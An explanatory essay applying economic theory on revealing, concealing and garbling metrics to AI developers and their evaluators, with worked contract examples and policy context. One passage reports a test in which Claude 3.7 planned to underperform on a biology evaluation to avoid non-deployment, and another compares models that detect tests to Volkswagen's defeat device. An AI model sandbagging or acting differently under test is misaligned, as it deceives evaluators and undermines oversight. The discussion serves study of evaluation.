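# Why AI developers reveal, conceal or garble capability metrics

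## What can an AI developer hide from its evaluators, and why would it?

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models. Most people who make decisions about a model had no part in building it, so they rely on measurements. The most common measurement is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. If a benchmark consists of 500 programming problems, a score of 80% means that the model's code passed the checks on 400 of them. The developer normally runs such tests before anyone else does, runs more of them than it publishes, and chooses which results outsiders see. Economists have long studied when regulated firms, sellers and employees gain by disclosing a measurement to those evaluating them, and when they do better to withhold or blur it. The same question applies to AI developers.

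### Who judges a model, and what depends on the result

An evaluator is anyone who judges a model and acts on the judgment, such as a hospital choosing between two suppliers or a leaderboard, which publicly ranks models by score. Governments also evaluate models. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In August the White House settled a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Evaluators also withhold information. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued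 for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) describes leaderboard performance as turning directly into market position, investment and regulatory attention. Test results can also determine whether a developer releases a model at all. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a document that sets out in advance what the company will do if a model has a dangerous ability. According to the survey of these frameworks in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Meta's framework rules out releasing a model that the company rates as high-risk, and xAI's ties its danger thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. A high score can therefore help a developer sell a model or keep the developer from releasing it, depending on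 what the benchmark measures.

### What the developer knows and outsiders do not

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal evaluations. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of this private, but grant that they can have legitimate reasons, such as security and intellectual property, for withholding some of it, including details of training data.

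Internal tests are the clearest example of what a developer can hide. Developers can afford to build private benchmarks that never appear on any leaderboard, and they control what outside testers learn about them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a trade-off in how much to share, since internal results help outsiders interpret their own findings and check the company's safety claims, but sharing them adds work and security risk. A company that worries mostly about leaks may share only a high-level description. Developers also decide who gets access to the model and in what form, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats, according to the literature that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews.

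A developer may also train many versions of a model before a release and publish the score of only the one it keeps. A reader who sees a score of 80% cannot tell whether the developer tried one version or thirty. Outsiders also don't see the systems a company keeps for its own staff, which at the leading companies are more capable than the public ones.

A developer can also hide how much a result cost to produce. A model may reach its score by drafting hundreds of answers to each question and picking one, which takes far more computing than answering once. *AI Agents That Matter* warns that unless evaluations control for cost, researchers will build extremely costly systems just to claim the top of a leaderboard. A buyer sees the score and a price list, but only the company knows what the answer cost to produce, and the economic theory depends on that number.

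A capability is hardest to see from outside when it has no score at all. Suppose a company publishes forty results for a new model but none for, say, tricking people into giving up their passwords. A reader can't tell whether the company never ran such a test or ran one and left out the result. Truong and colleagues represent this by giving the developer and the evaluator each a list of the tasks they know exist. The lists partly overlap, the developer's may contain tasks missing from the evaluator's, and some tasks that matter to society are on neither.

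The developer's knowledge is also incomplete, and the model may be one cause. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a test in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. The model wrote out a plan to stay under the 50% threshold by giving some wrong answers, then reconsidered and submitted correct ones. Researchers call such strategic underperformance sandbagging. It is a model's strategy and is separate from a developer's, in which people at a company choose what others get to see.

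In nearly all the older examples of rigged tests, people rigged them deliberately. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode, and some smartphones run software that boosts performance during common benchmarks. A developer that trained its model to recognise tests and behave differently in them would be doing the same thing. If the model came to do this without anyone intending it, the developer would be deceived too, and might publish a wrong score in good faith.

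### A test the buyer has never heard of

Suppose a government agency wants to buy an AI service to read and index a large archive of scanned case files. The developer has an internal test for such jobs, in which it runs its model on a sample of the pages, records how much computing and human correction they take, and classifies the archive as easy or hard. The agency doesn't know the test exists and has seen only the model's benchmark scores.

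The test result is a metric, meaning any variable from which an evaluator can infer a task's value or difficulty. Benchmark scores are metrics too. The developer *reveals* the metric by telling the agency that the test exists and showing it the true result. It *conceals* the metric by withholding it, and *garbles* it by adding random noise to the result before reporting it. For example, the developer might toss a coin for each archive. On heads, it reports the true class. On tails, it tosses again and reports "easy" or "hard" depending on the second toss. The report is then right three times in four on average. Garbling makes the metric less informative, but the developer doesn't choose the direction of the errors, as it would if it lied by reporting "hard" every time.

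A developer can hide the existence of a test as well as its result. An agency that knows about the test but not the result can ask for the result, make the contract depend on it, or treat a refusal as a bad sign. It can do none of this if it does not know the test exists. Wang, Jordan, Ligett and McAfee (2024) built their theory on this second case in *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, and were the first to pose the question of revealing, concealing and garbling in this form. They posted the paper in February 2024 and formally published it in April 2025.

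They call a metric that the evaluator doesn't know exists an unknown unknown. Their evaluator is otherwise powerful, since it sets the price and can collect and verify any data it has thought of. The developer cannot lie about the metric. It also cannot reveal only flattering results, because it must decide whether to reveal the test before the result for the job at hand is in. That last assumption fits a platform with access to all the records better than it fits AI, where a company can often wait for the result and then decide.

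*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators, too, have no independent way to find out that a system exists, let alone what it can do, when a company uses it only in-house. The paper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill that would require developers to provide code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, but officials cannot send a request to a company if they do not know that the law applies to it.

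A recent example of the shallower kind is OpenAI's hidden scores on a test that everyone in the field knew about. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better, and developers track it throughout pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal figures in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already understood the metric and lacked only the figures, and it published an analysis two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February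 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

### What the secret is worth

Economists call the party that sets the terms of a contract the principal, and the party that does the work and knows more about it the agent. In the archive example the agency is the principal and the developer is the agent. (The word invites confusion, since in AI an "agent" usually means a model that carries out tasks by itself.)

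Suppose the finished index is worth $10 million to the agency. Producing it costs the developer $4 million if the archive is easy and $6 million if it is hard, and as far as the agency knows, the two are equally likely. The agency makes one offer, which the developer accepts if it covers the cost. If the agency offers $4 million, the developer accepts only when the archive is easy, so the agency gains $6 million half the time, or $3 million on average. If the agency offers $6 million, the developer always accepts and the agency gains $4 million. The agency therefore offers $6 million.

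If the archive is easy, the developer receives $2 million more than its costs. This surplus is an information rent, which the developer earns because the agency cannot tell that the job is cheap. The rent averages $1 million over both kinds of archive. The developer does better not to reveal its test, because if it did, the agency would pay $4 million for an easy archive and $6 million for a hard one. The rent would disappear, and the agency's average gain would rise from $4 million to $5 million.

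If a hard archive costs $8 million to read instead, the developer has less reason to hide the test. Offering $8 million would leave the agency only $2 million, so it offers $4 million and gets no index half the time. Hard archives then go unread even though reading them is worth more than it costs. If the agency had the test, it would pay $8 million for those archives. The developer would only break even on them here, but real costs vary from one hard job to the next, and a price that covers the most expensive leaves a profit on the others. In that case, the developer may want the agency to know about the test.

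Wang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about how costs are distributed, the agent prefers to reveal metrics that single out the most expensive jobs and conceal those that single out the cheapest. In their example, a university tells a government funder how many low-income students it enrols but not how much it expects in private donations. They applied the theory to the prices of Uber and Lyft rides, not to AI companies. It fits AI more naturally when a metric shows how cheap a job is for the developer than when the metric is a benchmark score that shows how good the model is.

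### Buyers, regulators and rivals

The theory also includes only one evaluator. A real developer has several audiences, and a result that pleases one may hurt the developer's standing with another.

Buyers reward high scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades companies on how much they disclose about their models, observes that publishing evaluation results helps a company market its products as more capable than its competitors'. The companies were less forthcoming about risks, where they scored 32%, because few customers choose a supplier for disclosing them.

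A developer may want to hide some high scores from regulators. A high score on a test of hacking or of help with biological weapons may bring extra safeguards, delay or attention from officials, so the developer has much less reason to advertise it. It still has some reason to advertise a high hacking score, because a cybersecurity firm may want to buy that ability.

Publishing a capability metric also reveals it to rivals. If the developer in the archive example published its test, a competitor bidding for the same contract would learn roughly what the job costs the developer and how low to bid. Confidential reporting can avoid this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes provisions in California and New York for large developers to send officials quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, without publishing them. *What Should Frontier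 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that more openness about the use of AI in AI research could speed up the race between companies, but judges the risk minimal because regulators and third parties would gain better oversight. That argument is more convincing for disclosures made only to regulators than for public ones.

OpenAI released its perplexity figures publicly. Pachocki wrote that the decision "took some consideration" because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Eight days later, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. He was willing to start with figures that outsiders could not compare across companies, as long as each developer showed the trajectory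 of its own models.

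## Which metrics does a developer reveal, and which does it conceal?

The archive example allowed only two costs at a time, one for easy jobs and one for hard jobs. Wang and colleagues let costs vary freely from job to job. This shows how high the costs of the jobs a metric identifies must be before the developer reveals that metric, and how the developer's choice depends on what a finished job is worth to the evaluator.

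### The order of moves

An evaluator values a finished job at b. The developer's cost of doing the job, C, varies from job to job, and only the developer learns it. The evaluator knows the distribution of costs, F, where F(p) is the share of jobs that cost p or less.

The game runs in this order:

1. The developer decides whether to reveal a metric, X, that carries some information about the cost. It decides before it knows the value of X for the job at hand.
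2. The evaluator announces what it will pay. If it has never heard of X, it can only name one price. If the developer has revealed X, the evaluator can name a separate price for each value of X.
3. The developer learns what the job will cost and takes it if the price covers the cost. Otherwise nobody does the job and nobody pays.

If the developer conceals the metric, an evaluator that offers a price p gets a share F(p) of the jobs and keeps b − p on each, so it picks the price that maximises F(p)(b − p). Raising the price by a dollar gets it a few more jobs, but adds a dollar to what it pays for every job it would have got anyway. At the best price the two effects balance, so f(p)(b − p) = F(p), where f(p) is the density of costs at p, or roughly how many extra jobs the evaluator gets by offering one more dollar.

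The developer earns p − C on each job it takes and nothing on the rest. These earnings are its information rent. If it reveals the metric, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each value of X, using only the costs of the jobs with that value. The developer reveals the metric if doing so raises its average earnings.

### The same archive with a range of costs

Suppose the cost of indexing an archive is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 million, and an index is worth $1.5 million to the agency. With p in millions of dollars, F(p) = p, and the agency maximises p(1.5 − p) by setting a price of $750,000. The developer takes the three quarters of archives that cost less than that and turns down the rest. It earns an average of $281,250 per archive, counting the ones it turns down.

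Suppose the developer now has a threshold metric, a yes-or-no test of whether the cost is below a set level. The table shows what happens if the developer reveals such a test, for four levels. All amounts are averages over every archive.

| The developer's choice | Price below the threshold | Price above it | Archives indexed | Developer earns | Agency gains | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
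| Conceal the test | $750,000 | $750,000 | 75% | $281,250 | $562,500 | $843,750 |
| Reveal a test at $200,000 | $200,000 | $850,000 | 85% | $231,250 | $682,500 | $913,750 |
| Reveal a test at $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | 100% | $250,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Reveal a test at $750,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | 100% | $312,500 | $687,500 | $1,000,000 |
| Reveal a test at $900,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | 85% | $286,250 | $612,500 | $898,750 |

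The test at $900,000 identifies the most expensive tenth of archives. The developer would turn all of these down without the test, but with it the agency offers $1 million for each, because an index at that price still leaves the agency $500,000 better off. The developer accepts them all and makes an average of $50,000 on each, or $5,000 per archive across all archives. It loses nothing on the cheaper ones, because the agency has no reason to change its $750,000 offer for those: the developer would have turned down that price for the expensive archives anyway. So the developer reveals the test.

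The test at $200,000 identifies the cheapest fifth of archives. If the developer reveals this test, the agency pays $200,000 for those archives instead of $750,000, which costs the developer $110,000 when averaged over all archives. The developer gets part of this back because the agency, knowing that the remaining archives are more expensive than average, raises its price for them by $100,000. Averaged the same way, the higher price brings in $55,000 on archives the developer was already taking and $5,000 on archives that it makes worth taking. The developer would still be $50,000 worse off, so it conceals the test.

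Revealing a metric has two opposing effects in the model. It removes the rent on easy jobs, and it raises the price for hard ones, some of which then go ahead for the first time. With these numbers, the developer conceals any threshold below about $677,000 and reveals any above it. The worst threshold it could reveal is $300,000, which would cut its average earnings to $225,000. The best is $750,000, the price the agency would have paid anyway. Revealing that threshold doesn't change the price of any archive the developer already takes, and it makes all the others profitable.

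### When the developer reveals

Wang and colleagues prove the general version in two theorems. Theorem 1 concerns tests like the one at $900,000. It assumes that costs have an upper limit and that some jobs cost close to that limit. It also assumes that the cost distribution is smooth, that F flattens out above the concealed price, and that the ratio F/f rises with cost. These last conditions ensure that the evaluator has a single best price, and that this price rises as the job becomes more valuable to it. Under these assumptions, if b is neither too low nor too high, there is some level above which the developer prefers to reveal every threshold metric.

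By the theorem, b lies between the highest possible cost and that cost plus 1/f, where f is the density of jobs at the highest cost. In the archive example, b is between $1 million and $2 million.

If the job is valuable enough, the evaluator already offers a price that covers even the most expensive one, so more information can only lead it to pay less. At b = $2 million, for example, the agency offers $1 million for every archive and the developer averages $500,000. If the developer revealed the test at $900,000, the agency would cut its price for the cheapest nine tenths of archives to $900,000. The developer's average would drop to $410,000, so it does better to conceal every test it has.

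The evaluator won't buy expensive jobs that are worth less than they cost, even once it can recognise them. At b = $800,000, no archive that costs over $900,000 is worth indexing, so the test at that level doesn't change what the evaluator buys, and the developer has no reason to mention it.

A developer has the least reason to share cost information with the customers who need the job most, because customers who will pay whatever the hardest job costs already pay the developer more than the easier jobs cost.

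### When the developer conceals

Theorem 2 covers the other end of the range, where a test singles out the cheapest jobs. Besides the smoothness conditions, it requires that some jobs cost close to nothing and that the developer respond fairly strongly to price. At the concealed price, a 1% increase must bring in at least 1% more jobs (exactly 1% in the archive example). Under these conditions, the developer loses by revealing a test whose threshold is just above zero.

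For example, a test at $10,000 loses the developer more money than it gains. Only one archive in a hundred costs so little, but the price for each of these falls from $750,000 to $10,000, an average loss of $7,400 per archive across all archives. The agency raises its price for the other ninety-nine by just $5,000, and some of those are still too expensive to take, so the developer gets back an average of only about $3,700 per archive.

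The theorem guarantees concealment only for thresholds close to zero. How much further concealment extends depends on the distribution of costs. In the archive example it extends to thresholds as high as $677,000, but the theorem doesn't guarantee such a wide range for other distributions.

Most real metrics don't divide jobs at a clean cost threshold either. An internal benchmark may sort jobs into two groups whose costs overlap, or that differ in more than their average cost. Wang and colleagues work through a case in which half of all jobs cost the developer nothing and the other half have exponentially distributed costs, many low and a few very high. Their formula implies that the developer conceals a metric separating the two halves if the costly half averages less than a third of b. If the costly half averages b or more, the evaluator's best single price is zero. At that price the evaluator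 gets only the free jobs and the developer has no rent to protect, so the developer reveals the metric even though it identifies which jobs are free.

The developer's choice therefore depends on the other jobs as well as the cheap ones a metric flags, as it did when the hard archive's cost went from $6 million to $8 million. The paper's more general conditions depend on how sharply the two cost distributions curve, and the paper acknowledges that these conditions are harder to interpret. "Reveal the hard, conceal the easy" describes the extremes well but is only a rule of thumb for cases in between.

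### What the evaluator and society gain

The evaluator never loses when the developer reveals a metric, because it can ignore the metric and charge the same price as before. It changes its prices only when that makes it better off. In the table, the agency gains in all four cases, and it gains most from the test at $500,000, which the developer would conceal.

Total welfare, the sum of the two parties' gains, is less predictable. In the archive example, every test raises it, but the developer doesn't reveal the test that raises it most. The test at $200,000, which it conceals, would raise total welfare by $70,000, compared with $55,000 for the test at $900,000, which it reveals. Either test leads to 85% of archives being indexed, but the first adds archives that cost around $800,000 and the second adds ones that cost around $950,000.

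Revealing a metric can also reduce total welfare. Wang and colleagues give an example, modelled on a classic one by the economist Hal Varian, in which a metric sorts jobs into two equally common groups with overlapping costs. Jobs in one group cost from zero to $1 million, jobs in the other cost from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and every job is worth $1 million. The evaluator pays $625,000 per job if the developer conceals the metric, but $500,000 in the cheaper group and $750,000 in the more expensive one if the developer reveals it.

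The developer completes 37.5% of jobs whether it reveals or conceals the metric. But when it reveals the metric, it drops some jobs in the cheaper group that cost about $560,000 on average and takes on the same number in the more expensive group that cost about $690,000. The evaluator's average gain rises by about $15,600 and the developer's falls by about $23,400, so together they lose about $7,800, or 3% of the total. The developer would therefore conceal this metric, and a rule forcing it to disclose would help the evaluator but make the same amount of work more expensive. Wang and colleagues prove that total welfare can rise only if more jobs get done, so before a regulator demands a metric on grounds of efficiency, it can check whether disclosure would increase the number of jobs completed.

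Economists had already studied this problem from the other side, as price discrimination, in which a monopoly seller who learns more about its customers can charge different groups different prices. The seller corresponds to the evaluator and the customers to the developer. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) shows that, depending on what the seller learns, the extra information can produce any split of the gains in which customers do not lose by buying, the seller earns at least what it would from a single price, and their combined gains do not exceed the total available from trade.

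For the archives in the table, their result implies that some metric would leave the developer with as much as $437,500, compared with $312,500 from the best single threshold. The $437,500 is the $1 million the two parties would share on average if every archive were indexed, minus the $562,500 the agency can always secure without a metric. Such a metric would have to mix cheap and expensive archives in carefully chosen proportions, which a real internal test may not do. A metric that showed the exact cost of each archive would leave the developer with nothing. A developer that has dozens of internal tests and can decide how to group the results therefore has much more influence over the bargain than one that can only reveal or conceal a single yes-or-no test.

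### A second model with an unaware buyer

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) also supports this pattern. It studies a buyer who does not realise that some kinds of seller exist. The example is a government ordering a new weapon system without knowing all the technical details that drive a contractor's costs. Before the buyer offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment, the seller can point out possibilities the buyer has overlooked.

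Suppose the buyer thinks a unit costs the seller about $1 or $2 to make, and has missed a complication that can add another dollar. A seller whose cost is $3 will mention the complication, because otherwise no contract the buyer offers would cover its costs. In this three-cost case, the $1 and $2 sellers also want the buyer to know. Once the buyer offers a contract for $3 sellers, a lower-cost seller could take it and keep the difference, so the buyer has to give lower-cost sellers a larger profit to keep them from taking it.

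If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no seller mentions them, so the buyer never learns of them. A high-cost seller would look worse by comparison, and a low-cost seller would lose the rent it earns from being mistaken for one with higher costs.

This matches the result of Wang and colleagues, and the models differ enough to make the agreement informative. In Francetich and Schipper's model, the seller already knows its own cost when it decides whether to speak. The buyer also considers why the seller spoke, and learns only that certain costs are possible, not how to measure them. The pattern has limits here too. With more than three possible costs, a low-cost seller can lose by mentioning high costs, because the buyer may shift its attention to those and stop offering a contract that suits the low-cost seller.

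### From costs to AI capabilities

Wang and colleagues mention AI benchmarks as a motivation but don't test the theory on them, so applying it to AI developers is an interpretation. That interpretation depends on what is treated as the cost.

Capability metrics are most naturally read as information about what the developer spends to deliver a piece of work. That spending covers computing, engineers' time and people to correct mistakes, and it falls as the model becomes more capable. The developer therefore conceals an internal test showing that the model indexes typed pages correctly on the first pass, with nobody checking, because the test identifies the cheapest jobs. It has a reason to tell the customer about a test that predicts which archives will need several passes and a lot of human correction, since those jobs are the most expensive.

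This prediction is odd because AI developers announce their best scores on launch day. The mismatch arises because the model fixes b, the value of a finished job, so a metric can change what the evaluator believes about the developer's costs but not what it believes the work is worth. A high score on a public leaderboard mostly persuades buyers that they will get better work, and the model leaves out this effect.

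A small change to the archive example, which is not in the paper, shows how much depends on that assumption. Keep the costs as before, but suppose a quality test would show that the finished index is worth either $1.2 million or $1.8 million, with equal probability. If the developer conceals the test, the agency pays $750,000, based on the average value of $1.5 million. If the developer reveals it, the agency pays $600,000 or $900,000 depending on the result, and the developer's average earnings rise from $281,250 to $292,500. The developer would therefore reveal the test even before knowing the result. If it already knew the result was good, it would have a stronger reason to reveal the test, since its average earnings would then be $405,000.

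A developer may therefore consistently advertise quality and keep quiet about cost in the same negotiation. But a single benchmark score often gives information about both. A model that answers harder questions correctly probably produces a more valuable index and also needs less human correction. The stronger effect will differ between customers, and the theory doesn't determine which it is.

The game also assumes that the evaluator sets the price by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, roughly as a large buyer with a fixed budget does. Most customers of AI companies instead pay the developer's list price, so they can't use a cost metric to push it down. The theory therefore fits a government contract or a negotiated corporate deal much better than an ordinary subscription.

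The game can also describe regulation. The job is then a safety measure, such as a filter against requests for help with weapons, C is the developer's cost of building it, and the payment is whatever the regulator grants in return, perhaps a longer deadline or a lighter reporting duty. The developer would reveal tests that show the measure is hard to build and conceal tests that show it can be built in a week. The game fits regulation less closely, because a regulator can often order the measure without having to cover the developer's costs.

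A different game, from Truong and colleagues, suits leaderboards better. They write explicitly about AI developers. In their game, a developer's payoff is its published score, and it earns no rent from hiding its costs.

### What the result assumes

In Wang and colleagues' game, the evaluator is unaware of the metric until the developer reveals it. The evaluator then immediately knows how each result relates to cost and adjusts its prices accordingly. A real agency that had just learned of an internal test would need records of past jobs to work out that relationship, so its prices might change slowly or by the wrong amount.

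When a company designs and runs a test on its own model, the rule that the developer cannot lie holds only if the agency can rerun the test or inspect the records.

The developer also decides whether to reveal a test before it knows the result. This assumption matters a lot, as the test at $200,000 shows. Suppose the developer could wait for the result, then reveal the test if the archive was expensive and stay silent if it was cheap. As long as the agency remained unaware of the test in the silent cases, it would pay $850,000 for the expensive archives and still pay $750,000 for the cheap ones. The developer would average $341,250, more than it can get from any single threshold under the paper's rules, even though under those rules it should hide this test.

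That trick works best on customers who buy once. An agency that had seen the test for one archive would expect to see it for the next, and if the developer withheld it, the agency could infer that the archive was cheap. If it did, it would pay $200,000 for each archive without a test, and the developer would be back at $231,250. The paper's timing is therefore a fair approximation for a long relationship with one customer, but a poor one for a company that sells to many strangers.

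Finally, the game's only audience is the agency, and in the archive example a small leak to a rival would change the developer's decision. Revealing the test at $900,000 earns the developer $5,000 per archive on average, and the best threshold earns it $31,250. If showing the test to the agency also helped a rival underbid the developer on one contract in ten, the expected loss could easily exceed either gain, and the developer would then keep the test to itself.

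## When is a noisy metric better for the developer than a clear one?

Wang and colleagues extend their game to let the developer add random noise to a metric instead of revealing it exactly or concealing it. They find that adding noise sometimes benefits the developer more than either alternative, and that the evaluator sometimes gains too.

### How the noise works

The metric, X, takes two values, such as "easy" and "hard". The evaluator sees Y instead. With probability ε (epsilon), Y is the true value of X. Otherwise Y is a random draw, independent of the job, that comes up "easy" as often as jobs are easy in general. The developer picks ε before it knows the result for the job. At ε = 1 it reveals the metric, and at ε = 0 it effectively conceals it, because Y is only noise. If half of all archives are easy, the coin-toss report described earlier, which is right three times in four, has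 ε = 0.5.

The evaluator then sets one price for jobs labelled easy and another for jobs labelled hard. It doesn't need to know ε or even that X exists, as long as it knows how costs are distributed under each label. For a metric that splits jobs into equal halves, Wang and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the price for "hard" jobs rises steadily with ε and the price for "easy" jobs falls.

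Adding noise costs the developer nothing in this model, and the developer doesn't value secrecy for its own sake. Any benefit from the noise therefore comes from its effect on the prices.

### What "less informative" means

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if a decision maker can do at least as well with it in every decision problem. He proved that this holds if someone who has only the first experiment's result can imitate the second by adding randomness, and he proved the converse for problems with two possible states of the world. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states the general theorem that one source is at least as useful as another to every decision maker exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first. It credits the theorem to Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

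This standard is so strict that it leaves many pairs of metrics unranked, as the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out. One buyer may learn more from a speed test and another from an accuracy test. But noisy versions of the same metric can always be ranked, because anyone with the ε = 0.8 version can produce the ε = 0.5 version by adding more noise. The evaluator therefore never loses when ε rises. The theorem doesn't rank the versions for the developer, whose earnings depend on prices that the evaluator chooses.

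In another of the textbook's examples, two independent reports, each right three times in four, are more informative than one, since a reader could always ignore the second. If the agency could ask about the same archive repeatedly, and the developer tossed new coins each time, the agency would eventually learn the true class. To prevent this, the developer has to toss once per archive and stick to the result.

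### Randomised response and privacy

Survey researchers have used the same kind of noise since the 1960s. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) describes a method for getting honest answers to embarrassing questions. The respondent spins a pointer out of the interviewer's sight. It lands on group A with a known probability, and on group B otherwise. The respondent says only whether it landed on their own group. The interviewer can't tell which group any one respondent belongs to, but can use the known probability to estimate each group's share of the population.

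In *What Can We Learn Privately?*, Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) analyse such methods as "local" ones, which randomise each person's data separately before anyone processes it. They connect these methods to differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. Wang and colleagues prove that their garbling protects the metric's value for each job in this way. The evaluator can still see how common each value is.

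The developer's protection depends on ε. If half of all archives are easy, the label "easy" is (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times as likely for an easy archive as for a hard one. That ratio is 3 for the coin-toss report and grows without limit as ε approaches 1. The paper's privacy guarantee covers small values of ε, which mean heavy noise. In the examples below, the developer earns most with much lighter noise, at ratios of about 6.5 and 8.6. Privacy at those noise levels is fairly weak.

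### An example in which noise pays

Suppose half of the agency's archives cost the developer nothing to index, perhaps because it has already processed copies. Each of the others costs between zero and $1 million, with every amount equally likely. The developer has a metric that separates the two halves. Wang and colleagues study several cases with free jobs, but the figures for this one are new calculations from their model.

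The agency sets a price for each group of archives that share a label. If a share q of the group is free, a price of p (in millions of dollars) buys a share q + (1 − q)p of them, and the agency keeps b − p on each. Its best price is b/2 − q/(2(1 − q)), or zero if that is negative. The developer accepts free archives even at a price of zero, since it breaks even on them.

The table gives results for two values of an index. Each noisy row uses the ε that earns the developer the most, about 0.73 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. At these values, the labels are right 87% and 90% of the time, respectively. Earnings and gains are averages over all archives.

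| Value of an index | Developer's choice | Price if labelled free | Price if labelled costly | Archives indexed | Developer earns | Agency gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Conceal | $0 | $0 | 50% | $0 | $500,000 |
| $1 million | Garble | $0 | $423,000 | 68% | $67,000 | $577,400 |
| $1 million | Reveal | $0 | $500,000 | 75% | $62,500 | $625,000 |
| $1.51 million | Conceal | $255,000 | $255,000 | 63% | $143,800 | $787,500 |
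| $1.51 million | Garble | $0 | $697,000 | 81% | $145,100 | $972,400 |
| $1.51 million | Reveal | $0 | $755,000 | 88% | $142,500 | $1,040,000 |

When an index is worth $1 million, an agency that hasn't heard of the metric offers nothing, because any positive price would cost it more on the free archives than it would gain from the others. The developer then has no rent to lose, as in the earlier case with free jobs, and wants the agency to know that some archives are costly.

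The developer does better with a noisy metric than with full revelation because it gains more from one kind of wrong label than it loses from the other. When a free archive is labelled "costly", the developer receives $423,000 for work that costs it nothing. These windfalls average $28,300 over all archives. When a costly archive is labelled "free", the agency offers nothing and the developer declines, losing only the profit it would have made, an average of $8,400 over all archives. The agency also knows that some archives labelled "costly" are free, so it pays less for that label than it would if the metric were clear, which reduces the developer's gain by another $15,500. Overall, the developer is about $4,500 better off than if it had revealed the metric.

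For this value of an index, the developer's average earnings are ε(2 − ε)/(8(1 + ε)), which peak at ε = √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Whenever an index is worth less than $2 million, some level of noise earns the developer more than full revelation, but not always more than concealment. When an index is worth $1.6 million, the developer earns $172,500 by concealing the metric, $160,000 by revealing it, and less than $172,500 with any noisy version.

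### When the evaluator gains too

Whether the agency benefits from noise depends on what the developer would do without it. At $1.51 million, a developer that could only reveal or conceal the metric would conceal it. If it can also add noise, it garbles the metric, which earns it $1,300 more and leaves the agency $184,900 better off. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and neither worse off. At $1 million, the developer would have revealed the metric, and the option of noise earns it $4,500 more but costs the agency about $47,600.

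In this example, both gain only within a very narrow range. The developer prefers concealing to revealing once an index is worth more than $1.5 million, and above about $1.52 million it also prefers concealing to any amount of noise. Other cost distributions may give a wider range. Wang and colleagues give an example with exponentially distributed costs, which average 0.01 for half of the jobs and 0.5 for the other half, and a finished job is worth 1. There too the developer prefers garbling to concealing and concealing to revealing. Their formulas imply that the best noise raises the developer's earnings by only about 1%, while the evaluator gains more than 10%.

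A developer with so little to gain might not bother. The agency has much more at stake, and would do better still if it could pay the developer for the clear metric. At $1.51 million, moving from the noisy metric to the clear one would bring the agency another $67,600 and cost the developer only $2,500. But the agency can't offer to buy a metric it has never heard of, so the developer has to mention it first.

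After the developer reports a noisy version of a metric, the agency may be able to track down the original and demand it. The developer would then earn $142,500, less than if it had said nothing, so a developer that expected this would conceal the metric. An agency that wants to hear about further metrics therefore has a reason to keep its promise to accept noise. Wang and colleagues make the same point about platforms. The promise is more credible if the agency will deal with the developer many times.

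Related work also finds that noise can help or hurt. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination Under Privacy Constraints*, Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024) study a seller, again the counterpart of the evaluator, who sets prices for groups of customers but, with some probability, sees a random group's data instead of the true data. Across all ways of dividing customers into groups, this masking lowers both the best and the worst result the seller can get. It raises the customers' worst result but can lower their best, because a less certain seller may risk a high price. More masking doesn't always strengthen these effects. Unlike the evaluator in Wang and colleagues' game, this seller doesn't initially know the overall distribution (here, of what customers will pay), so noise can also mislead it about the whole market.

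### Noise and total welfare

Total welfare is never lower under the developer's preferred amount of noise than under concealment (Lemma 2 in the paper). The developer can't be worse off, because it could have chosen to conceal, and the evaluator never loses from extra information.

Lemma 4 compares the developer's choice with the one that maximizes total welfare, counting both parties. At any level of noise, a little more information adds at least as much to total welfare as to the developer's earnings, because the evaluator never loses from it. The developer therefore never chooses more information than is best for total welfare, and often chooses less. In both halves of the table, total welfare is highest with a clear metric, but the developer chooses a noisier one. Full disclosure isn't always best for total welfare, however. In the earlier example with overlapping cost groups, revealing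 the metric lowered total welfare, and the developer preferred to conceal it.

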